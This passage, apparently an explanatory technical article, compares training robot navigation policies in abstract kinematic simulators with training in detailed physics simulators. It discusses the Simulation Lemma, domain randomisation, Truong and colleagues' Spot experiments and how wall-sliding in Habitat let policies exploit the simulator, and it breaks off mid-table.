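# Training agents in abstract simulators instead of detailed physics: what is gained and what is lost

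## What a simulator can leave out, and what that does to learning

A simulator is a program that computes what would follow if a robot, a car or an aircraft took a given action. Engineers train software in simulators because practice in the real world is slow and wears machines out. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) cites a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across that needed 65 hours of driving before it could move about without collisions, and notes that batteries run flat and parts break. A simulator can run faster than real time, and a simulated crash damages no hardware.

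A detailed simulator computes motion from forces, contacts and joint torques in small time steps. An abstract simulator drops some variables of the real task or replaces their physics with a simple rule. For example, a robot may move directly to its next position, or a car may be a rectangle on a map. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) dispute that more realistic physics makes for better robots when the task is finding a way through a building, though they describe that presumption as "almost self-evident".

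The difference between abstract and physics-based simulators is one of degree. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), lists what even physics-based simulators usually simplify. Most treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid, many reduce contact to points with a simplified law of friction, and few include the battery. Since no simulator is complete, the practical question is which details a given task can do without.

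### Policies, rewards and states

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) for choosing its next action from what it observes.

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward, and a discount factor g between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy's value is the expected sum r0 + g·r1 + g²·r2 + …, where r0, r1, r2 and so on are the rewards it earns at each step. With g = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of a reward now. Most of what affects the value therefore happens within roughly 1/(1 − g) steps, here 100. Kearns and Singh (2002) call this the horizon time in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial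 Time*.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a robot, this holds only if the state includes everything relevant to what happens next.

Transfer means using a policy outside the setting in which it learned, usually by moving it from simulation to reality. The reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the real world, though Aljalbout and colleagues use that name for the difference between the two environments and call the difference in results the performance gap. They also note that transfer does not require the two environments to match, because a policy can be robust to the differences between them.

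### One walking robot, four descriptions

Suppose a two-legged robot has to cross an apartment to reach the kitchen. A designer can describe the robot by its joints. The state then includes the angle and speed of every joint and the position and tilt of the trunk, and the action is a torque for each motor. The simulator computes many times a second how the feet push on the floor and how the body moves as a result. A policy trained in this simulator has to learn to stand before it can learn to reach the kitchen.

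The designer can instead describe the robot by the velocity of its body. The action shrinks to three numbers (forward speed, sideways speed and turning speed), and separate software, the low-level controller, turns them into motor signals. There are two ways to simulate the resulting motion. Dynamic simulation still computes how forces and contacts move the body. Kinematic simulation ignores forces and moves the body directly to the position the command implies. Truong and colleagues, who compared the two, write that kinematic simulation "teleports" the robot.

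In a more abstract simulator, the robot is a point on a map with two coordinates and two velocities. Its legs, width and heading are left out, and the walls are lines it cannot cross. At the most abstract level, the state is the name of a room and the action is "go to the kitchen". The simulator then puts the robot in the kitchen, perhaps with some chance of failure.

Kinematic simulation takes much less computation than dynamic simulation. The navigation policy of Truong and colleagues issues one command a second while their physics runs at 240 steps a second, so each decision requires 240 physics steps in dynamic simulation and none in kinematic simulation. A training episode for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, allows up to 150 decisions, or 36,000 physics steps in dynamic simulation. Training time falls by less than a factor of 240, because both kinds of simulation have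 to render a camera image for each decision.

Coarser actions also make it much easier to learn which action earned a reward, because there are fewer candidates. Suppose the walk to the kitchen takes 30 seconds and the reward comes at the end. If the policy sets torques 240 times a second, the reward is 7,200 decisions away, and with a discount factor of g = 0.99 its discounted value at the start is practically zero. With velocity commands the reward is 30 decisions away, and with room names it is one.

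### Three omissions, and a different fault

A designer who moves from simulating joints to simulating rooms leaves out state variables, physics and detail in the actions. These omissions often occur together, but they need not. A simulator can keep every joint angle as a state variable but leave out the physics, moving the joints straight to their commanded positions without checking whether the motors are strong enough. A simulator can also simplify the actions to velocity commands and still compute every footfall.

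Missing action detail is the easiest omission to fix, provided that a low-level controller exists and roughly carries out the agent's commands. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, assume such a controller wherever the simulated and real actions differ. Missing physics makes the simulated next state wrong by some amount. When state variables are missing, there may be no single correct next state for the simulator to compute.

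A wrong parameter is a more ordinary fault. Suppose the simulator models floor friction but sets it at 0.8, while the real floor has 0.5. The policy may overshoot its turns. The standard remedies are to measure the real floor and correct the number, or to use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters at random during training so that the policy does not depend on any one value. Deng and colleagues call this fault parametric mismatch, and they observe that most research on transfer from simulation deals with it, explicitly or implicitly.

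If a simulator leaves out a variable, it has no value for that variable that could be corrected. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one example, battery voltage, which drops under load and also varies with temperature and age. As a result, the motors can fall short of torque just when the robot accelerates hard. In a simulator without a voltage variable, the torque is always available.

The two faults overlap somewhat. Over a short run, an old battery has much the same effect as a lower torque limit, so a designer who randomises that limit will probably account for it. Randomising a constant works poorly when the hidden quantity changes quickly and in response to what the robot has just done.

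### The abstraction map and the hidden state

Deng and colleagues make this precise with an abstraction map, a function φ from the full state of the world to the smaller state that the abstract simulator keeps. The map can sort states into a finite number of classes (every position in the kitchen becomes "kitchen") or drop some coordinates. For the NAO, a small humanoid robot, their map reduces a state of 30 numbers, including the joint configuration, to four numbers, the position (x, y) and the velocity (vx, vy). They assume that the designer knows φ, and they consider this a mild assumption because the perception software on many robots already extracts such variables.

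The map sends many full states to the same abstract state, so it can erase a difference that matters. Deng and colleagues give the example of two NAO robots, one with a stable stance and one that has become unsteady after a rapid change of direction. Both can have the same x, y, vx and vy. The steady robot can continue on its route, while the unsteady one needs a different action, such as slowing down until it recovers. A policy that receives only these four numbers has to treat the two robots alike.

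The loss also breaks the Markov assumption. Write s for the abstract state and a for the action. In the real world, seen through φ, it is generally the case that

Pr(next s | present s, present a) ≠ Pr(next s | present s, present a, previous s, previous a).

A sharp turn makes unsteadiness more likely a moment later, so the previous state and action carry information about the present. The agent can now observe only part of the world, although the world itself has not changed.

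An invented example shows why this makes an accurate abstract simulator hard to build. Suppose a steady robot completes a commanded turn 99 times in 100 and an unsteady one 60 times in 100. A cautious policy leaves the robot unsteady in 2% of the moments when it commands a turn, so an observer who records only the four numbers finds that turns succeed about 98% of the time. A policy that zigzags leaves the robot unsteady 40% of the time, and the same observer measures about 83%, even though the abstract state and the command are the same. The success rate therefore depends on how the policy drives, as well as on the robot and the floor. If a designer measures the rate under one policy and then trains another in the simulator, training will make the measured rate wrong by changing how the robot drives.

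Dropping a variable is harmless if, for any given action, all the full states that φ merges give the same reward and the same probabilities over next abstract states. Jakobi's trivial example is the colour of objects around a robot that has only sonar. The joint angles of a walking robot do not meet this condition exactly, but they can come close if the low-level controller is good. When the controller keeps the robot steady under any reasonable command, knowing the joint angles adds little to a prediction of where the body goes next. Much of the case for abstract simulators in robotics seems to rest on this. Where the controller is less good, a policy with a memory of recent states and commands can recover part of what φ erased, and Deng and colleagues use this in their method for correcting abstract simulators.

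### How far a small error can carry

Kearns and Singh proved the basic result on training in an imperfect model and named it the Simulation Lemma. They studied agents that explore an unknown environment and build a model of it from what they see, to find out how accurate the model must be before the agent can rely on it. They showed that if every transition probability and every average reward in the model is close enough to the truth, then any policy's expected return in the model is within a chosen tolerance of its expected return in reality. The required accuracy depends on the number of states, the horizon and the largest possible return.

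A later form of the lemma is easier to use. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the simulator have the right rewards but slightly wrong transitions. Let e be the error per step in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that simulator and reality give to any event in the next step. Then the value of any policy in the simulator differs from its real value by at most

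g·e / (1 − g)².

The square comes from multiplying two factors of 1/(1 − g). At each step, the simulator can put a share e of the probability on the wrong next states, and a run that reaches a wrong state can lose at most all its remaining reward, which is worth up to 1/(1 − g). The number of steps that count is also about 1/(1 − g), and multiplying these by e gives e/(1 − g)². The extra factor of g appears because a transition affects rewards only from the next step on.

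With g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. The largest possible value is 100, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point per step can distort a policy's value by about a tenth of the maximum. Errors in the reward matter much less, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes. A reward that is wrong by 0.001 at every step shifts the value by at most 0.1. With a longer horizon, at g = 0.999 and the same e, the bound is 999 out of a possible 1,000, which rules out almost nothing.

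Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that part of this pessimism comes from the way the bound is usually proved. The usual proof adds more misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has reached 1. They apply each new error only to the probability that the simulator and the real environment still share, which gives a bound that cannot be improved. The new bound is about 9.0 in the first example and about 500 in the second.

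Training picks the policy with the highest simulated reward, which favours policies whose reward the simulator overstates. In the worst case, the simulator understates the best real policy's reward by 9.9 and overstates the chosen policy's by 9.9, so the chosen policy can be up to 19.8 worse in reality than the best one. Lobel and Parr derive this factor of two. In practice, the extreme form of this overstatement is the simulator exploit, behaviour that earns reward only because the simulator differs from the real task.

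The lemma is hard to apply to abstract simulators because it compares two processes with the same states, and once φ has dropped some variables, the real world no longer has one set of transition probabilities over the abstract states. We can still define e as the worst error over all values of the hidden variables, but it may then be very large. In the invented example above, a simulator in which every turn succeeds is wrong by 0.01 for a steady robot and by 0.4 for an unsteady one. With e = 0.4, the bound is far above the maximum value and therefore uninformative, though the average error under the cautious policy is below 0.02. The same survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses an average error, measured on collected data. This version needs an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data, as the zigzagging robot example shows.

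### Why average return says little about rare accidents

The lemma bounds an expected sum of rewards. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight with a small example, which also shows that such a sum can hide a high chance of failure. In a robot version of their example, the robot earns 1 for every step it stays on its feet and nothing after a fall, from which it never gets up. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it falls with probability 0.001 per step. With g = 0.99, its value is 100 in the simulator and about 91 in reality, so it seems to transfer fairly well. But at one decision a second, the chance that it has fallen within 1,000 steps, or 17 minutes, is 63%. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) contains a lemma on how this error builds up. After H steps, the simulated and real distributions over states can differ by as much as H times the error per step, up to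 a maximum of 1. With e = 0.001, the bound reaches 1 at 1,000 steps, so the lemma no longer rules out that the two distributions are completely different.

Rarer accidents are even harder to detect. If the real chance of a fall is one in a million per step, its effect on the value is about 0.01 out of 100, which no one would notice among the ordinary variation between training runs. Yet a robot that makes one decision per second and works around the clock would fall about once every 12 days. A simulator with e = 0.001 may set the chance of that fall at zero, or at a thousand times the true figure, and still count as accurate to within 0.001. The condition limits the absolute error in a probability, but for a rare event the relative error matters. A heavy penalty for accidents does not fix this, because it widens the range of the rewards and the bound widens in proportion.

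Good average performance in an abstract simulator, or even after transfer, is weak evidence about collisions, falls and other events that happen once in many thousands of decisions. Evidence about these events has to come from tests designed to detect them.

### Brooks, Jakobi and minimal simulations

In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a 1991 conference paper, Brooks explored the difficulties of transferring programs evolved in simulation to real mobile robots. Artificial evolution tests many controllers, keeps the ones that score best and varies them. The same transfer problem arises in reinforcement learning. Mataric and Cliff argued in 1996 that building more careful simulators would not scale to complicated robots, because the simulators would become so slow to run and so laborious to design that they would lose their advantage over real robots.

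Jakobi started from the premise that every simulator models only some features of the world, and models those inaccurately. He proposed choosing a small "base set" of interactions between robot and environment, just enough for the task, and modelling only these carefully. Everything else in the simulator is arbitrary, and the designer varies it at random from trial to trial, so widely that no controller can score well consistently by relying on it. The designer also varies the base set, by smaller amounts, so that controllers learn to tolerate its inaccuracies. This is an early form of domain randomisation, although the modern technique mostly corresponds to the second kind of variation, which applies to things the simulator does model.

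Jakobi's example was a T-shaped maze. A small wheeled robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on one side, and at the junction has to turn towards the side where the light was. Its infrared sensors reach only about eight centimetres, so nearly everywhere in the maze their readings are the same as in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi modelled the corridor, the response of the wheels and the difference between bright and dim light. The sensor readings at the junction were harder to model, and he treated them as filling, without trying to make them accurate. The whole simulator took about 300 lines of code and two look-up tables with a total of 152 values. He reports that controllers which scored reliably in the simulator worked very robustly on the real robot. So did those from a second experiment, in which a robot had to tell a triangle from a square by camera and steer towards the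 triangle. Both tasks were simple, and he judged success by whether the robot reliably did the job, which he admits can be somewhat subjective.

If a simulator adds noise in every trial, a controller can come to depend on it. In experiments that Jakobi and two colleagues reported in 1995, the simulator added more noise than the real robot had, and added it in every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise, scored well in simulation, and failed badly on the real robot. Jakobi therefore varied the noise level between trials.

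Randomisation of this kind teaches the policy to act without the missing variable, without restoring it. This is adequate for the junction of a T-maze, but less clearly so for a biped that cannot tell whether it is about to fall. If the simulated point sometimes overshoots its turns at random, the policy will probably learn to turn gently all the time, because it cannot tell when it needs to. Jakobi noted that no successful controller evolves when there is too much random variation, and that a designer too eager to save computing time may leave out so many features of the real world that those remaining are not enough for the task.

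## A walking robot that learned to navigate without simulated legs

Jakobi's robots had wheels and very simple tasks. Truong and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Meta AI, tried a bolder simplification on a harder problem. They trained four-legged robots to navigate furnished buildings in a simulator that didn't model how the legs worked, and compared this with training in a simulator that computed every footfall. The policies trained without simulated legs did better both on a real robot and in simulation, even when the simulator used for testing included the legs.

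### Two levels of control

The robot must reach a point in an unfamiliar building without a map. It receives the goal as coordinates relative to its starting point. A forward-facing depth camera measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a motion sensor tracks how far the robot has come. An episode succeeds if the robot gets within a set distance of the goal (42.5 cm for Spot) within a limited number of decisions. The routes are up to 30 metres long, and Truong and colleagues discarded those that were nearly straight.

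The policy is a neural network with a memory of earlier images. Once a second it receives the depth image and the goal's position and outputs a velocity command. For Spot, these commands are limited to 0.5 metres per second for movement and about 17 degrees per second for turning.

Kinematic training moves the robot directly to the commanded position. If the robot would overlap an obstacle there, it stays where it is (some simulators let it slide along the wall instead, which causes other problems). In dynamic training, the low-level controller sets where each foot should land, and the Bullet physics engine computes the contacts 240 times a second. Both use the same reward, which gives 10 points for reaching the goal and a bonus for progress, with small penalties for collisions and for walking backwards. A fall carries a 5-point penalty and ends the episode, but the robot can fall only in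 dynamic training, because kinematic training doesn't simulate its legs.

The experiment used two simulators (Habitat and iGibson) and three robots (Spot and Unitree's A1 and AlienGo). For each combination, the group trained three policies from different random starting points. Each policy trained for three days on eight graphics processors. The test consisted of 1,100 episodes in 110 scanned interiors not used in training.

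### Results in simulation

The kinematic policies outperformed the dynamic ones both with and without simulated legs, even though the dynamic policies had been trained with them. In tests with simulated legs, the A1 reached the goal in 62.1% of iGibson episodes under a kinematic policy and 24.2% under a dynamic one, and its kinematic policies led by about 20 percentage points in Habitat.

The choice of leg controller complicates this comparison. Truong and colleagues trained with a hand-designed controller that had already worked on a real A1 but followed commands rather poorly on the other robots. They ran the main tests with a second controller, which computes the best torques from a model of the robot. It followed commands better but was too slow for training. The dynamic policies therefore also faced an unfamiliar controller in the tests, although the paper describes them as working in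 the conditions they had trained in.

An appendix gives the fairer comparison, in which the policies are tested with the same controller used in training. In this comparison, kinematic AlienGo policies trained in Habitat and tested in iGibson succeeded in 68.9% of episodes, and dynamic ones in 45.4%. The kinematic policies still did better in every case except the A1 policies trained in iGibson. The training controller was known to work for the A1, so the exception may mean that dynamic training does better when the simulated legs are good, though a single case is weak evidence for that.

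### The trials on Spot

The group ran the real trials in a 325-square-metre office building lobby with couches, bookshelves and tables. They chose five routes averaging ten metres in length. The robot walked each route once with each of the three policies in a condition, for 15 episodes per condition. The group could also run the same routes in simulation, using a scan of the lobby that they had kept out of training.

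On the real robot, Boston Dynamics' own controller moved the legs. Its workings are secret, and nobody outside the company can simulate it accurately. The manufacturer's collision guard was also on, set to activate within 10 cm of an obstacle. Truong and colleagues counted a collision whenever the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle, so their collision counts measure near-collisions. Path efficiency in the table below is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route walked, with failed episodes counted as zero.

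| Training | Success in simulation (%) | Success on real Spot (%) | Path efficiency on real Spot (%) | Decisions per episode | Near-collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, dynamic | 60.0 | 40.0 | 28.2 | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson, dynamic | 20.0 | 67.7 | 46.6 | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat, kinematic | 93.3 | 100.0 | 82.7 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| iGibson, kinematic | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.2 | 33.1 | 4.5 |
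| Habitat, kinematic, separate noise | 80.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 | 27.1 | 2.5 |
| Habitat, kinematic, combined noise | 80.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 | 22.7 | 2.8 |

(The 67.7% is as printed. Ten successes in 15 episodes would be 66.7%.)

The dynamic policies commanded low speeds and often got stuck near furniture. Truong and colleagues think the policies learned to move slowly because the simulated legs became unstable at higher speeds. The real Spot doesn't have this problem, so moving slowly only made it take longer to navigate.

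Fifteen episodes are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A policy with a true success rate of 82% would still succeed in all 15 about 5% of the time. The episodes are also not independent, because each set of 15 comes from three policies on five routes in one room. If they were independent, a difference as large as 15 successes against 6 would rarely arise by chance, and a difference of 15 against 10 would do so about 4% of the time. The direction of the result still seems reliable, at least for this robot in this lobby, but the 100% success rate is not a good estimate of how often such a policy would succeed elsewhere.

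Even the kinematic policy from Habitat came within 20 cm of something about three times in an average walk of about ten metres. A guard was ready to intervene, so the trials are weak evidence of how often the robot would hit things on its own.

### Adding measured noise

A robot never moves exactly as commanded, but kinematic simulation leaves out this error. To model some of it, Truong and colleagues sent the real Spot random velocity commands in an empty room, one second at a time, and recorded the difference between the commanded and measured velocities. They collected 6,000 samples with one direction commanded at a time and another 6,000 with all three combined, then fitted a normal distribution to the errors in each direction for each set. During training, the simulator drew a random error from these distributions at each step and added it to the policy's command.

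The errors were small and averaged close to zero. In the combined data, their standard deviation was 0.054 metres per second forwards, about a tenth of the top speed, and 0.065 sideways. Truong and colleagues describe Spot's controller as very good and highly tuned, and expect an open-source controller not tuned for the robot to do worse.

With noise in training, path efficiency in the lobby rose from 82.7% to 87.8% with the separate samples and 88.8% with the combined ones. Near-collisions fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.5 and 2.8, respectively. Success was already 100% without noise, so it could not improve. These differences are small for 15 episodes, so the noise model probably helped a little, but the main result does not depend on it.

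### More experience or less overfitting

Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage of kinematic training, one of which is speed. In the same three days, a kinematic policy for the A1 took about 500 million steps in Habitat, while a dynamic policy took about 25 million. At one decision a second, that is roughly 16 years of walking for the kinematic policy and less than ten months for the dynamic one. Even the longest dynamic runs in the appendix reached only 50 million steps, a tenth of the kinematic total.

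The other reason is overfitting. A policy trained with simulated legs can adapt to the faults of those particular legs, which is useless or harmful elsewhere. A dynamic policy for the A1 trained in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of episodes there and 22.3% in iGibson, with simulated legs in both. The two simulators use the same physics engine through different software, so fairly minor differences seem to have lowered the policy's success rate.

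The appendix reports this gap at three stages of training. For the A1, it was 7.8 percentage points after 12 million steps, 26.7 after 25 million and 27.2 after 50 million. At the same stages, it was 5.7, 5.4 and 8.1 for AlienGo and 14.0, 21.6 and 15.6 for Spot. Truong and colleagues interpret this as overfitting that mostly grows with training. But some growth would appear without any overfitting. A policy that succeeds in only 10% of episodes in Habitat early in training can lose at most 10 points in iGibson, so the gap can widen as the policy improves.

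Because the main comparison holds training time fixed, the kinematic policies had more experience. They also had no faulty physics to adapt to, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed. Training a dynamic policy for 500 million steps could separate the two effects, but at 2022 speeds this would have taken about 60 days on the same eight processors. Stopping kinematic training at 25 million steps and comparing the policies at that point would take less compute.

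The AlienGo and Spot policies that trained dynamically in iGibson lost even when tested there with the same leg controller. Overfitting alone cannot explain this, because a policy overfitted to one simulator should at least do well in it. Lack of experience can explain it, and so can the difficulty of learning to navigate when the legs follow commands badly and the robot sometimes falls. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) similarly argues that tuning a simulator to match a robot's hardware limits can get in the way of learning. It proposes training a policy first in an idealised simulator, then transferring it to the tuned one, with motion from the first as a reference.

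The dynamic policies from iGibson support the same conclusion. They succeeded in 20% of episodes in the simulated lobby and in about two thirds of episodes in the real one. This suggests that they had learned to navigate tolerably well, but that the simulated legs executed their commands poorly while Spot's real legs carried them out. Policies that had mainly adapted to their simulator should have done better in simulation.

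The amount of training experience may not fully explain the kinematic policies' success. Truong and colleagues put Habitat at about 1,200% faster than iGibson. If that ratio held during kinematic training, the iGibson policies trained for about 40 million steps, not far above the 25 million for the dynamic policies in Habitat. They still reached every goal in the lobby. The step count is a rough guess, since simulator speed is only one part of training speed.

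Deng and colleagues later summarised the study as showing better transfer from kinematic training "particularly when the wall-clock time of training is limited". That reading is sensible, and it means the advantage could shrink as physics engines get faster. Engines that simulate thousands of robots in parallel have since reduced the time that physics-based training takes.

### What the experiment leaves open

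Truong and colleagues first listed as a limitation that their method relies on a robust controller on the real robot. Most robots come with one, but accuracy varies, and a less accurate robot may need a better model of its errors. They proposed a neural network that would predict the error from the robot's previous states and actions. They also wanted to know whether the finding holds for other tasks. They recommended speed over realism only for tasks that an agent can perform with abstract actions such as velocity commands.

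*Streamlined Robot Training*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, adds that the study did not include an end-to-end system, one that computes the robot's motion without splitting the task into two levels. All the policies in the study command velocities and leave the legs to other software. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training the upper level, and does not show whether a robot could learn to walk without simulated legs.

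### When a simple motion rule is too simple

Spot moved slowly and changed its commands once a second. *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* (Bono, Poirier and colleagues, 2024) studies a wheeled robot that moves at up to one metre per second and keeps moving while it computes its next command. It makes three decisions a second, and each command takes effect a third of a second after the image it is based on. In that time the robot can travel 33 cm and turn by almost 60 degrees, so the policy has to predict where the robot will be.

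Bono and colleagues did not simulate motors or friction. They modelled the robot and its controller together, as a system that approaches the commanded speed with some delay and perhaps some overshoot:

rate of change of a = f²·(v* − v) − 2·z·f·a.

Here v* is the commanded speed, v is the actual speed and a is the acceleration. f sets how quickly the robot responds, and z sets how strongly its oscillations are damped. The model has separate values for speeding up and slowing down, and for driving and turning, giving eight parameters in total, all estimated from recordings of the real robot. It runs 30 times a second and needs far less computation than a full physics simulation.

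A policy trained with instant changes of velocity succeeded in 98.0% of episodes when the simulator also changed velocity instantly, but in only 0.8% when it used the robot's measured response. A policy trained with the measured response succeeded in 97.4%. On the real robot, the first policy succeeded in 4 of 20 episodes and the second in 8, a difference that could easily be chance. A third policy, trained to move in fixed steps of 25 cm and turns of 10 degrees, succeeded in 3. Training with the measured response clearly helped in simulation, but most of the gap between simulated and real performance remained.

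The closest recent test on a legged robot gives a clearer result. *EIDA* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that received ten commands a second and walked at up to one metre per second. The baseline policy trained with a simple motion rule that limited acceleration but was not fitted to the real robot. The other policy trained with two models fitted to about 44 minutes of data on how the Go2 responded to commands, one for how the body moves and one for the velocity that the robot's own sensors report. This policy also received its five previous velocity readings. In two indoor courses, it reached the goal without touching anything in all 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 for the baseline.

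The baseline faced a harder test than the plain kinematic policies that scored perfectly on Spot. Qian and colleagues counted any contact as a failure, while Spot had a collision guard and could come arbitrarily close to obstacles. The Go2 also moved up to twice as fast. A simple motion rule may be good enough to find a route but too crude to steer through a narrow gap.

The real trials changed the motion model and the policy's memory together, so we cannot tell which one helped. Qian and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a wheeled robot in a physics simulator, without a route planner to guide it. The full method succeeded in 81.67% of trials, against 72.33% without the fitted motion model and 73.33% without the velocity history. The fitted motion model alone barely raised the success rate, from the baseline's 71.67% to 73.33%. This makes sense if the robot's response depends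 on recent commands, which a policy without memory cannot take into account. The noise used for Spot was of a different kind, because the simulator drew it anew at every step.

Both groups improved the abstract simulator by fitting it to a real robot rather than by simulating motors and contacts. Truong and colleagues had already recommended simple motion models built from real data. *FlashNav* (2026) introduced a two-dimensional simulator in which the fitted Go2 policy trained in about five minutes on one graphics processor. The paper's policies also ran on several kinds of physical robot without further training.

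### Evidence on the other side

Other navigation policies have fared worse when run in simulated physics. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested models that follow written directions through a building. The models had been trained with idealised motion and were then run on physically simulated humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots. Success fell by 34% relative to the original setting. Some robots fell over or got stuck, but camera height and lighting also affected performance, so the physics accounts for only part of the loss.

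A kinematic simulator may also be a poor place to test a policy, even if it is a good place to train one. In *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (Juhasz and Pfister, 2026), a language model wrote 16 navigation programs for a simulated Go2, half of them with access to a research paper on route planning. In a kinematic simulator, 6 of the 8 programs written with the paper completed the course, as did 5 of the 8 written without it. With simulated physics, the figures were 2 and 7. Six of the 16 programs completed the course in only one simulator, 4 in the kinematic one and 2 in the physics one. The programs were not trained in either simulator or tested on a real robot, so this is evidence only that the two kinds of test can rank programs differently.

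Outside navigation on land, realism seems to help more often. In *CORL-AUV* (2026), an underwater robot trained with a model derived from fluid dynamics transferred more consistently than one trained with simpler models, even with domain randomisation. With an added disturbance of 0.907 kg, the robot trained with a simpler model succeeded in simulation but failed in reality. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), a field study of a boat that collects floating waste, reports that a better model of the boat's actuation helped more than refining the sensor noise, but cautions that the priorities depend on the task. For robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares normal physics with deliberately distorted gravity, friction and bounce. Realistic physics somewhat improved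 results on the real robot, but realistic images improved them more.

Simulating the legs during navigation training has also become more practical. *QuadVerse* (2026) describes a camera-based policy that issues velocity commands five times a second while a fixed leg controller runs at 50 Hz in the simulator. A correction learned from recordings of real legs accounts for motor errors. The policy trained in 1,024 parallel simulated environments, then ran on the physical robot without further training. This setup removes much of the speed disadvantage that the dynamic policies had in 2022. Training a kinematic policy for the same number of steps and testing it on the same robot would show how much of the kinematic approach's original advantage remains.

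## Virtual robots that slid along walls

In the kinematic simulation that trained Spot, a robot about to hit an obstacle stayed where it was. Many simulators instead let the robot slide along the wall, as video game engines often do to make movement smooth for a human player. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) found that trained policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding, and that success rates in such a simulator poorly predicted which policy would do best on a real robot.

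The simulator was Habitat. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Habitat* and described sliding as part of "a more realistic collision model". It was more realistic than the simulators they compared it with, which moved the agent between fixed points one or two metres apart, or between the free cells of a grid, where it could not collide with anything. In Habitat, a command to move 25 cm forward could fall short or carry the agent off course, as can happen to a real robot.

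### How the reward taught the shortcut

Kadian and colleagues trained their policies with a method that Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) had introduced in *DD-PPO*. At each step, the agent's reward is its progress in metres along the shortest route to the goal, minus 0.01. At the end, it receives a reward of 2.5 times its path efficiency (the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the actual route). There is no penalty for touching a wall.

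Ignoring discounting, the progress rewards on every route that reaches the goal add up to about the starting distance to the goal. The rest of the reward favours routes with few steps and a short measured length, and sliding can help with both.

Suppose the agent meets a wall at 30 degrees. The wall continues for two metres, after which the agent should resume its original direction. It can move 25 cm forward or turn by 10 degrees. To avoid touching the wall, it needs three turns to line up with it, eight moves forward and three turns back, or 14 steps. If it keeps moving forward instead, the simulator cancels the part of each move that points into the wall and keeps the rest, about 22 cm, so the agent passes the wall in 10 steps. The four steps saved add only 0.04 to the reward, but the reward has no penalty for sliding.

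The other gain comes from Habitat measuring each step as a straight line from start to end, even if the agent had slid around a corner in between. An agent that slid 12 cm along one wall and 9 cm along the next, at a right angle, would have covered 21 cm, but Habitat would record 15 cm, on a line through the wall. Path efficiency cannot exceed 1, because the formula never uses a route length below that of the shortest route, but the distance left out at corners can offset detours elsewhere.

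Early in training, the agent moves almost at random and often hits walls. With sliding, many of these collisions still bring it closer to the goal, so it earns a reward and training makes the same move more likely. If the wall stopped the agent, it would receive only a 0.01 penalty for the move and would have to learn to turn away. A policy trained with sliding gets no practice at turning away. On the real robot, bump sensors force a stop on contact. The camera image then barely changes, so the policy may well command the same move again. Kadian and colleagues ended a trial after 40 collisions because by then the robot was typically stuck.

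Detailed physics engines have exploits too, but this one required only a simple rule for contact.

### The same room, real and simulated

To find out how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three different arrangements. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scan into Habitat. They used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and ran the same code on it and its simulated copy.

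They trained nine policies, each for 500 million steps. The policies differed in their input (a depth camera, a colour camera, or depth estimated from the colour image) and in the training simulator's settings for sliding and for random errors in movement. Each policy attempted five routes in each arrangement, three times in simulation and three times in reality, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulator could complete the other 405 in under a minute.

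The group then calculated what they call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. Let s_i be the score of policy i in simulation and r_i its score in reality, and let S and R be the averages over all the policies. The coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

Σ(s_i − S)(r_i − R) / √( Σ(s_i − S)² · Σ(r_i − R)² ).

It is 1 if the points (s_i, r_i) lie on a rising straight line, and near 0 if the policies' simulated and real scores have no linear relationship.

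With the settings of a 2019 navigation competition held in Habitat, which allowed sliding and had no movement errors, the coefficient was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for path efficiency. Nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but success on the robot varied widely. When the nine policies were compared by path efficiency, the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

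Kadian and colleagues then kept the policies fixed and changed the simulator used to test them. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of movement error. The best setting, with sliding off and no movement errors, raised the coefficient to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for path efficiency, and reduced the number of reversed pairs to 5. The table shows path efficiency in the room for all nine policies.

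| Input | Movement errors in training | Sliding in training | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | half | off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | full | off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
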